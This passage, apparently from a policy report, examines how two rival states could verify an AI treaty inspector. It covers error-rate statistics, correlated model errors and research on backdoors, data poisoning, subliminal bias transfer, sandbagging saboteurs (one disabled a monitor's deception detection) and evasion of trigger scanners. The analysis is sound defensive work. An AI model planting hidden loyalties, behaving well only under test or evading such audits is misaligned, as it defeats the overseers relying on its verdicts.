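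The base model also creates a gap. If A and B start from weights that somebody else published, they can repeat only the training they add themselves and must trust the rest. They could repeat every step if they trained a model from scratch on public data. But this would cost far more and probably produce a weaker inspector, and neither state could read all the training text.

Kaneko's main result offers some help against backdoors that enter a model only through wrong answers in its training data. He proves that a saboteur cannot give these backdoors cryptographic protection. The model has to learn the trigger rule from the planted examples, so a defender with equally many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can learn it too.

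Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was simple, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples already marked as triggers, and the weights do not provide them. Experiments in finding hidden aims test how well auditors do without marked examples. But A and B would have the training data, which would include any planted examples. B's officers could judge every example independently and look for answers they disagreed with. At ten minutes each, 200,000 examples would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of work for one person, which a government could easily afford.

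This would not catch specially crafted inputs with correct answers, which Kaneko's proof does not cover. It would also work poorly where honest people disagree. If officers from the two countries differed on 5 per cent of the examples, B would have to investigate 10,000 disputed answers and would struggle to tell a few dozen planted ones from the honest disagreements.

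## Measuring an inspector's errors when the right answers are disputed

Honest disagreement between officers can hide planted training examples, and it also makes the finished inspector's error rate hard to measure. To measure it, States A and B need cases whose right answer they both accept. Real violations would make the best test, but they should be rare, and a state that commits one will try to hide it. Neither state will hand over its working command systems for practice. Even with a complete log, the two states may disagree about what counts as "human approval". Nobody is known to have a collection of labelled violations of a treaty like this one, whereas developers of software for satellite images can test it on labelled photographs.

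### Why half the accusations could be false

Suppose A and B have 1,000 command systems between them, and 20 of these break the treaty. The inspector catches 95 per cent of violations and clears 98 per cent of compliant systems. For simplicity, assume it never returns "no finding".

| | Accused | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In violation | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Compliant | 19.6 | 960.4 | 980 |
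| Total | 38.6 | 961.4 | 1,000 |

The inspector judges about 98 per cent of the systems correctly, yet about half of its accusations are false. It correctly accuses 1.9 per cent of all systems and wrongly accuses 1.96 per cent. There are 49 compliant systems for every violation, so even a small error rate among the compliant systems produces about as many accusations as the real violations do.

A verdict of "compliant" is much more reliable. Only about one cleared system in 960 is in violation, compared with one in 50 before the inspection. But this figure assumes that the 95 per cent catch rate holds for the kind of violation the host commits. A host that has practised against its own copy of the inspector will choose a violation that the inspector tends to miss.

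The false-accusation rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent for nine accusations in ten to be true. A and B could instead inspect every accused system again. If the second inspection had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 18 true accusations and only 0.4 false ones. A different person or system, one that errs on different cases, would have to do the second inspection, because the same inspector would probably repeat its mistake if run again on the same log.

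### How many cases a treaty would need

Statisticians have a simple rule for an inspector with a perfect test record. If it makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. To see why, suppose its error rate is p. Its chance of getting through n cases without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

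because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

To show that an error rate is below 1 per cent, A and B would need 299 cases without a mistake. For 0.1 per cent they would need 2,995. They would need that many compliant cases to test for false accusations and the same number of violations to test for misses, so about 600 agreed cases in total for 1 per cent and 6,000 for 0.1 per cent. For the 1 per cent threshold, a single mistake in either group would raise the number of cases needed in that group from 299 to about 474.

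Two governments would have the resources to do this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes how students and lawyers at a university project produced 1,042 legal questions with checked answers. Reviewers edited 93 per cent of the questions before approving them. But in most areas of law only one specialist reviewed the answers, so the project did not measure how often specialists would disagree. A and B would need at least one reviewer from each side for every case.

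Testing cannot practically confirm much lower error rates. To show that the inspector errs less than once in a million cases, A and B would need 3 million cases of each kind. At one hour per case, writing and checking one set would take about 1,700 working years. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

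The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real inspections. If engineers made 3,000 cases by changing the names and times in 30 stories, those cases could provide little more evidence than 30 would.

Giving each case to the inspector once may not be enough either. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes an AI agent that completed a task safely in 27 of 32 attempts and did damage in the other five. A single attempt would have missed the damage 84 per cent of the time. At that failure rate, a tester would need 18 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the damage at least once. A and B could make the inspector give the same answer whenever it reads the same log, but then they should test it on several wordings of each log.

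### Planted violations and secret cases

A and B could get agreed answers by staging the violations themselves, since both would know what they had planted. Their engineers would build a mock command centre and, for example, have its model send a strike order thirty seconds before the officer approves it, then backdate the approval. This should work well for measuring whether the inspector notices altered times, missing approvals and copied signatures.

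But the engineers can only plant tricks they have thought of. An inspector that catches 95 per cent of their violations might catch far fewer of those devised by a military that has spent a year trying to fool it. A and B could hold contests in which each side tries to get a violation past the inspector, which would give a more pessimistic and more useful figure. However, both states are also hosts, so a team that discovers a good trick has a reason to keep it for its own country's use.

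An inspector may also be able to tell an invented command centre from a real one. Help Net Security compares military models that behave well under observation to malware that stays inactive until it has left the test environment. A sabotaged inspector could likewise behave well only during tests if the mock logs had some feature that real ones lacked, such as tidy spelling.

Each side could instead write its own cases and keep them secret until the test, so that no one could train the inspector to pass them. A might include records from its own past exercises, which would be more realistic than anything the two sides could invent together. A could run these cases on its own copy of the inspector, but B would then have to trust A's report of the score.

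In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a system that runs one party's secret test on another party's secret model and releases only the result. On a language model with 7 billion weights, using a secure enclave slowed the test by about 1 per cent. Cryptography alone raised the time per question from about 0.05 to 12 seconds and required nearly 40 gigabytes of communication per question. At that speed, 6,000 short cases would take about 20 hours, though real command logs would be much longer than the test questions.

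Rajore and colleagues also ask how to tell whether a hidden test is any good. B could mark some compliant cases as violations, so that an honest inspector would appear to favour A. To check for this, the two states could reveal a random sample of cases to each other after the test, then discard them. If B had falsified 5 per cent of its answers, a sample of 60 would expose at least one about 95 per cent of the time. However, A would have to reveal cases too, including any real records among them. A could gain some private confidence in the inspector by testing it on cases too sensitive to reveal, but B would have no reason to accept the resulting error rate.

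### Estimating errors from disagreement

Doctors have a similar problem when they assess a new medical test and have no perfect test to compare it with. Statisticians developed latent-class methods to estimate error rates in this situation by comparing the results of several imperfect tests on the same patients. If A and B had two or more inspectors, they could apply these methods to real inspections, where nobody knows the right answer.

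Suppose there are 100 violations among 1,000 systems. Two inspectors each catch 95 per cent of them and never accuse a compliant system. The first catches 95, and the second catches about 90 of those. An analyst who sees only the verdicts can estimate both catch rates and the total number of violations. The second inspector found about 90 of the first one's 95 violations, so its catch rate is about 95 per cent. By the same reasoning, so is the first one's, and there must be about 100 violations in total.

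This works only if the two inspectors make their mistakes independently. Suppose that 40 of the 100 violations are strike orders disguised as target lists, and both inspectors treat such lists as harmless. Each inspector catches 95 per cent of the other 60, which is 57, and both catch about 54 of the same ones. The analyst divides 54 by 57, again gets about 95 per cent, and concludes that there are 60 violations and that the inspectors miss very few. In fact each inspector catches only 57 per cent of the violations, and the analyst's figures leave out the 40 disguised orders.

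The best-known method, by Hui and Walter, also allows for false accusations. It needs two inspectors and two groups of systems with different rates of violation, such as those of the army and the navy. For each system, both inspectors accuse, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The shares of these four outcomes add up to one, so each group supplies three independent numbers. The six numbers from both groups are just enough to solve for six unknowns: the two catch rates, the two false-accusation rates and the two rates of violation. Shared misses and shared false accusations would add at least two more unknowns, and the six numbers could then fit many answers. A related method by Dawid and Skene handles a larger panel of observers, but its basic form also assumes that they err independently.

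*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested Hui and Walter's method on computer classifiers of breast tumours, where the right answers were known. For one classifier, the two estimated error rates were within 0.03 and 0.002 of the true values. The estimates of how common the positive cases were were much less accurate. The method gave 82 per cent in one group, where the truth was 64 per cent, and 3.5 per cent in the other, where it was 12 per cent. An error like the second would lead A and B to believe that treaty violations were less than a third as common as they were.

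Some statistical models allow for shared errors, and *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares several in simulations. But the analyst still has to assume how the errors are related. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) reports a finding by Albert and Dodd that models with different assumptions can fit the same data equally well and give different estimates of accuracy. If A's statisticians preferred one assumption and B's another, they might never be able to tell from the verdicts alone who was right.

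### Separately written programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the classic experiment on independent errors, used missile-defence software. In it, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar readings justified launching an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with each other. Engineers at the time hoped that a majority vote among several such programs would almost never be wrong.

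Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. By the rule of three, passing them meant that a program's failure rate was probably below 1.5 per cent. In the million tests that followed, even the worst program failed less than 1 per cent of the time, and six programs never failed.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so in 1,255 tests, including two in which eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked whether the angle was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

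In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so using two had not helped. They blamed the difficulty of the problem rather than ambiguity in the specification, which an earlier project had tested and corrected. They stressed that they had studied only one problem and that voting might still be worthwhile. Supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

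Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Of the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, at least two failed together in 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Many programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points, and this mistake appeared in all three programming languages. Other failures occurred because the specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle.

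Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Those 419 failures remained because two of the group's three programs contained the same mistake, which a majority vote cannot correct. Comparing two separately built inspectors could similarly expose mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they share.

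### Shared errors among language models

AI inspectors would probably share more mistakes than they would by chance, even if different companies built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

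The pattern has continued in recent systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they all made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation between errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

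n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4, so a unanimous verdict from the three models would be much weaker evidence than it seems.

Adding more models does not solve this, because a vote cannot produce the right answer when every voter is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed the same 17. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all 67 would fail about seven or eight. Chen proves that such correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails together, so A and B would have to measure it on cases with known answers.

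Shared mistakes can also favour one answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of those errors, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5 per cent of items. If a group of inspectors were similarly biased towards "not compliant", a second inspection by another member of the group would remove few of the false accusations.

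Unusual cases may be the worst ones for the treaty. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that programs written by twelve models failed together more often on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. If a treaty left routine checks to simple software, the AI inspectors would receive mainly borderline cases.

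None of these experiments used models that rival armed forces had trained separately. Such models might share fewer errors, particularly if each favoured its own country. Mixing different kinds of judge seems to help. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Including human judges could add more variety. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

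A and B should not use another AI to supply the missing right answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as the judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their answers as correct when they share its mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for measuring accuracy and finding shared errors. A few hundred cases with agreed answers would therefore be valuable even if A and B used statistical methods for everything else. They would show whether two inspectors tended to fail together, which the inspectors' verdicts on real systems could not show.

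### Disputes that testing cannot settle

Suppose officers from A and B separately label 1,000 test cases and disagree on 80 of them. In 30 of these, someone misread a time or overlooked an approval, and the officers can settle these disputes of fact by checking the log again. In the other 50, they agree about everything that happened. The officer in the log approved each order after two seconds, which A's officers count as human approval and B's do not.

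If the inspector follows A's reading and makes no other mistakes, A will calculate an error rate of zero and B will calculate 5 per cent. Testing it on 10,000 similar cases would produce about 500 disputed answers and the same two error rates. An inspector that sided with each state in half of the disputed cases would have an error rate of 2.5 per cent by either standard. It would apply neither reading consistently, even though the equal error rates might look fair.

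More capable AI would not remove the dispute, because the evidence does not determine which reading is right. A vote among AI models would be a poor way to choose, since they could all favour the same reading for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Models also make mistakes on legal questions whose answers are known. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on Colombian law. The best model answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and only about half of the legal rules that the models cited in their written answers were correct. The models had to answer from memory, and an inspector with access to the treaty text should do better. But specialists had approved the answers used in that test, and the question of the two-second approval has no answer to test an inspector against until A and B agree on one.

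The negotiators can turn some disputes over meaning into questions of fact. If they decide that an approval counts only when the officer has had the target's image open for at least thirty seconds, the inspector can check this and the engineers can test how well it does so. The officer might still not look at the image during that time. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose, which needs a separate analysis.

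Testing can show the negotiators where they need such rules. If 40 of the 50 disputed cases involve quick approvals, one clause about approval time could settle most of them. The negotiators could also attach the agreed cases to the treaty as examples of what its words mean. They would have to publish those cases, or at least show them to both armed forces, so nobody could use them as a secret test afterward.

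Some cases would remain in dispute, and the inspector could answer "no finding" in those cases. If 5 per cent of inspections involved disputed cases, A and B could expect about ten "no finding" verdicts in every 200 inspections. A state that wanted to break the treaty could then try to make its violation look like a disputed case.

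## Experiments on hidden aims and national bias in AI models

Agreed test cases can show how often an inspector makes honest mistakes, but a state that planted a flaw would choose one that the cases were unlikely to reveal. Theory shows that some planted flaws are undetectable, but not how often investigators would find the kinds that engineers can plant today. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure this by planting flaws in AI models and asking other people or AI systems to find them.

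The hidden aims in these experiments were planted by researchers, often colleagues of the investigators, who revealed them afterwards. A hostile state would have more time and money and would never reveal what it had planted. The success rates below are therefore probably higher than States A and B could expect against each other with the same tools.

### Looking for a hidden aim

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, an American AI company, trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The model exploited the quirks of reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

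Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and using the interpretability tools were key to finding the objective.

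B would have both kinds of access to a jointly built inspector, because it would hold the weights and the training data. But suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A has planted something, and B's search has a 42 per cent chance of finding it and never raises false alarms. If the search finds nothing, B should still think there is about a 13 per cent chance that A has planted something. That is some reassurance, but probably not enough to base a treaty on.

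### Accusing harmless models

The 2025 game had only one model, which had a hidden aim. Two later games included both saboteurs and harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that deliberately did badly on tests under certain conditions. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting test data, but did not train them to hide the sabotage.

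| Game | Did the planters try to fool the investigators? | Investigators | Models judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor and colleagues, first round | Yes | Three or four people with 160 working hours, who could question the models and read their internals | 1 of 5 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second round | Yes | The same team with 80 more hours, now allowed to train the models | 2 of 5 |
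| Treutlein and colleagues | No | One person with two hours and an AI agent | 5 of 5 |

In the first round of the game by Taylor and colleagues, the investigators missed one saboteur and accused all three harmless models, a worse result than they could expect from random guessing. This is the most worrying result for A and B, because the planters were allowed to do what a malicious developer would do. A false accusation would also do more harm between rivals than between colleagues, since the joint project might end if B's engineers wrongly accused A's of sabotaging the inspector.

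The game produced a promising remedy. Training a saboteur on a single correct answer to the test it was sabotaging restored its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement was not reliable evidence of sabotage. A and B could train their finished inspector a little more on cases they had both approved, whether or not they suspected sabotage. However, training on other tasks did not remove the sabotage, so the approved cases would have to include the kind that the saboteur had chosen to underperform on.

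The perfect score in the game by Treutlein and colleagues depended on the human. The AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, but its summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The averages hid clear evidence against the other two, which the human found by reading the individual conversations with the most worrying scores. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor had switched off the monitor's ability to detect deception. B should therefore have its own officers read the inspector's most suspicious test answers instead of relying on an average score.

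### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A few games are too few to show which investigation methods work. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not readily disclose. One behaviour, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, is close to what A and B fear.

An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best extra tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. On the models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across all the tools. Tools for reading a model's internals helped with some of the easier models, but on the hardest ones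 they did slightly worse than chat alone.

These figures may understate what a state could do today, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from 2025. But allowing it ten guesses makes it look more capable than it was. All 56 models had hidden aims, so the experiment could not show what the investigator would have reported about a model without one. It would presumably have made ten guesses anyway, leaving B with ten unfounded suspicions about an honest inspector.

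Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, much as a rigged inspector might go easy on one country. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. The investigator then used a tool that made the models write messages as if they were the user. The models wrote as Anthropic employees, which prompted the investigator to compare how they treated different companies. It identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the easier versions. B could likewise ask the inspector to invent command logs and check whether any unit or phrase appeared suspiciously often.

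Asking a model whether it has a secret is much less useful. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 questions about hidden aims to an unmodified model that had none, and it falsely confessed on four of them. Investigators also can't rely on ordinary conversation to expose a model that does have a hidden aim. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only converse with a model failed to detect a planted loyalty to one politician, and that naming the politician helped them only a little.

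It is also uncertain how far these rates apply outside the laboratory. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Scanning for triggers

A backdoor that responds to a fixed phrase gives investigators something more definite to look for. Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to reconstruct the phrase without knowing it in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, even a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 21 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of raising none.

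The scanner relies on a poisoned model sometimes repeating the trigger when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this idea on a different backdoor, connected with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. The paper's own method, which compares a model's internal activity with another model's, did make that text stand out.

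Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for backdoor triggers without running the model. A formula applied to the weights identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The models were tiny by current standards, and Khilar found that someone who knows the formula can plant a backdoor that defeats it.

B should therefore keep its scanning methods secret, along with some of its tests, and run the scans on its own copy of the weights. It can also rescan the weights years later, when better methods exist. The risk that B might eventually find a backdoor and publish it could deter a saboteur in A's team. But finding the backdoor later would not undo any false verdicts the inspector had already given.

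B could also look for the moment when a trigger takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites detectors that monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. Given a triggered case and an ordinary one, the detectors rated the triggered case as more suspicious over 99 per cent of the time. A and B could run such a detector beside the inspector and withhold any verdict that set it off. But the detectors were tested on models that researchers had built for study, and a saboteur could practise evading a detector that both sides had approved.

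### How few documents are enough

Planting a backdoor in a language model takes little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough, but 100 were not.

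Researchers had assumed that a poisoner would need a fixed share of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they are trained on more text. The largest models in this experiment were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the same 250 documents still worked. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

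Spot checks would be almost useless against this. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments), and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, there were roughly 155 million of them. A random sample of 10,000 would have a 1.6 per cent chance of including at least one planted document, and B would have to read about 1.9 million to have a 95 per cent chance. Even a base model older than the treaty carries some risk, because somebody may have poisoned the public text it learned from.

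A and B have more control over the examples they add themselves. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further, so adding thousands of clean examples would not weaken the effect of the planted ones. But officers could read a set of 200,000 examples in full, and even a random sample of about 2,400 would probably include at least one of 250 planted ones.

AI can help with the reading. Lamerton and Roger asked a small AI model to rate 100 random training examples for signs of the loyalty they had planted. When one example in eight was planted, five of the seven it rated most suspicious were planted. When one in 32 was planted, it gave its top rating to three examples, one of which was planted. That sample should have contained about three, so the model probably missed some. It also flagged about 2 per cent of the clean examples. At that rate it would flag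 some 4,000 clean examples out of 200,000, which officers could review in about 670 hours at ten minutes each.

Sabotage would be harder for B to detect than the gibberish in the experiment. Anyone who reads a training document that turns into random characters will notice it, and anyone who sees the inspector produce gibberish will stop the inspection. But a training example that teaches the inspector to answer "compliant" would look like any other approval. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened another planted behaviour, in which the model switched from English to German. B could ask for extra clean training at the end, but could not be sure how much would be enough.

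### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that harmless-looking data can carry a bias, an effect they called subliminal learning. If so, reading every example would not be enough to find the bias. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student becomes more likely to choose the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

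For A and B, this would mean that A's engineers could use an AI biased toward the verdict "compliant" to write thousands of training examples on an unrelated subject. B's officers could read and approve every one without noticing the bias. The inspector could even pick up a bias by accident, if A's engineers used a national AI model to write examples and nobody knew that the model was biased.

However, Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They found it only when they trained the student with LoRA, a popular shortcut that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same instructions as during training and in 13 per cent when it had none, compared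 with 9 per cent before training. As easy precautions, A and B could train all the inspector's weights and word its instructions differently in training and in use.

Other experiments suggest that these precautions may not be enough. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences instead of listing numbers. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the sentences had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 points when they contradicted the preference. The paper concludes that filtering data by content looks insufficient, but tracking where the data came from and testing the model that wrote it may still work.

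The effect is weaker, or at least less certain, when the teacher and student come from different model families. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that early attempts to pass traits between families mostly failed, perhaps because they used numbers, but that ordinary language can carry a trait across. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites a set of concise answers that passed biases between families, and none of the tested defences could reliably detect them.

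Attempts to clean the data have had mixed results. One approach is to trace which training examples did most to create the trait and remove them. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that this does not work reliably. It separated the harmful examples much better when the trait was a preference for dogs than when it was a preference for elephants. A month later, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reported a method that identified and prevented the transfer without making the student model worse at its task. Its tests also used animal preferences, and it is too early to say how well the method would work against someone trying to defeat it.

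The two states should record who or what wrote each example in a joint training set. People from both states could write the most important examples, such as the borderline approvals. If they need AI to write the rest, they could choose a model that both sides have examined and that comes from a different family than the inspector. B might want its own model to reword everything A supplies, but B's model could then pass on a bias of its own.

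### Favouring one country

An inspector could favour one state without a trigger, either because somebody trained it to or because most of its training text about armies came from one country. The experiments above are more informative about favouritism that was trained in deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely, so a bias absorbed from one country's military writing could be harder to detect than the preference for Russia that they planted.

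Unlike the auditors in most of these studies, A and B know who would benefit, so they can test for favouritism by swapping the countries. Lamerton and Roger similarly repeated an audit with four other politicians in place of the real beneficiary. The model's loyalty showed in 18 per cent of answers for the real beneficiary and in 4 to 8 per cent for the others. But this worked only when the auditors also knew which circumstances triggered the loyalty. A separate test without that knowledge found no meaningful difference.

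To test the inspector for national bias, engineers could take 1,000 invented logs and make a second version of each with A's and B's names, ranks and units swapped. A fair inspector should give both versions the same verdict. If the verdicts differed in 40 pairs, and the version attributed to A received the harsher one in 30 of them, an inspector with no bias would produce a split that uneven only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

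A and B can run this test without agreeing on the right answers. They can disagree about whether a two-second approval counts as human control and still agree that the answer should not depend on whose officer gave it. They could therefore run the test on the disputed cases, which they cannot use to measure accuracy.

Swapping names would miss some kinds of bias. If A's officers write short approvals and the inspector treats short approvals as careless, it will judge A more harshly whatever name is on the log. The engineers could also swap the writing styles and translate each log into the other side's language. A changed verdict might then reflect a bad translation, so bilingual officers would have to check any pair of logs that received different verdicts. The test would also miss a backdoor unless one of the logs contained its trigger.

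Some favouritism may spread beyond its intended target, which would make it easier to notice. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model only on examples of loyalty, with no examples of when to withhold it, the loyalty extended to some politicians similar to the intended one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a comparable pattern with preferences for 30 colours, which passed most strongly between similar colours. An inspector biased towards B might also be lenient towards B's allies. A could check for this by including logs from several other countries, although a careful saboteur would try to train the spillover away.

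A fair inspector may accuse one state more often than the other. If A's command systems are faster and its officers approve more orders per minute, an inspector that applies the same limit to both states will accuse A more often. A's government may then call the inspector biased, and a swap test would be the best evidence of whether it is.

### When AI judges the auditors

Most of these studies used AI to score the results because people could not read so many conversations, but AI scoring has its own biases. Lamerton and Roger compared their AI judge with human labels on 50 conversations, and it agreed in 45. In the other five, the judge flagged disloyal behaviour that the humans did not. Treutlein and colleagues asked an AI judge to look for subtle flaws that could indicate sabotage, and it found some in the work of harmless models too. If A and B used such a judge to audit their inspector,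 they should expect it to err towards suspicion.

An AI judge may make the opposite mistake with a model that resembles it, since judges tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. In the Claude experiment, the judge that measured the saboteurs' behaviour was a version of the model they were made from, and it still found sabotage. But a reader of Anthropic's post on the online forum LessWrong asked whether an AI system with a hidden aim would report the same aim in a copy of itself, and suggested testing this by having the altered models audit their own copies.

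A and B should therefore avoid building the inspector and its auditor from the same base model. Each side could use its own auditor and first test it on a dozen inspectors, some clean and some with flaws planted by a joint team. Each would then know how often its auditor flagged a clean inspector and how often it missed a flaw, at least for flaws that the other side was willing to show it.

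## Prototypes and security tests of sealed inspection rooms

The inspector has to run on a computer inside State A's facility. However carefully States A and B test the inspector, each will suspect any computer that the other has touched. The most developed design for dealing with this comes from Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. In his 2026 design, each state brings its own computer into a sealed room, so neither has to trust the other's chips. Simple optical parts control what goes in and out. The design is also called "Glass Perimeter" because the two states' computers are connected only by light passing through glass.

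Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. He wrote it for AI data centres, so A and B would have to adapt it to a command centre.

### One inspection, step by step

Suppose A's model drafts a strike order at 14:07. The draft leaves the servers on an optical fibre, mixed with file transfers, engineers' log-ins and other traffic. A device called a network tap copies the traffic, cuts it into slices and computes a fingerprint of each slice. The tap is too simple to tell which slice contains the order.

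B receives only the fingerprints. A watches the same line through a splitter and computes the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic, so it can confirm that B's device sent nothing else. The tap doesn't record the time, because the last digits of a time stamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side notes when the fingerprints arrive. A keeps the traffic and writes a manifest of what each group of slices contains.

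Weeks later, B picks some fingerprints at random and sends the list into the sealed room over a one-way link. A has to deliver the matching data. The room holds at least three small groups of computers, including one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each group receives the same data and works separately.

1. Each computer reassembles the slices and checks them against the fingerprints and A's manifest.
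2. It runs A's model again on the same input, to confirm that the declared model produced the draft order.
3. It screens the result for violations. An AI inspector would do its work at this step.
4. The computers compare verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

If nothing is wrong, the released message just repeats the fingerprints that B asked about. Otherwise, it can point to the fingerprints of the suspicious data.

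This arrangement would ease the dispute over erasing the inspector's memory. A keeps the records and B's fingerprints stop A from rewriting them, so the two states can wipe the computers and still repeat the inspection, even years later with a better inspector. A can't know today what that inspector will notice. If A can no longer produce the data behind a fingerprint, it fails the inspection outright.

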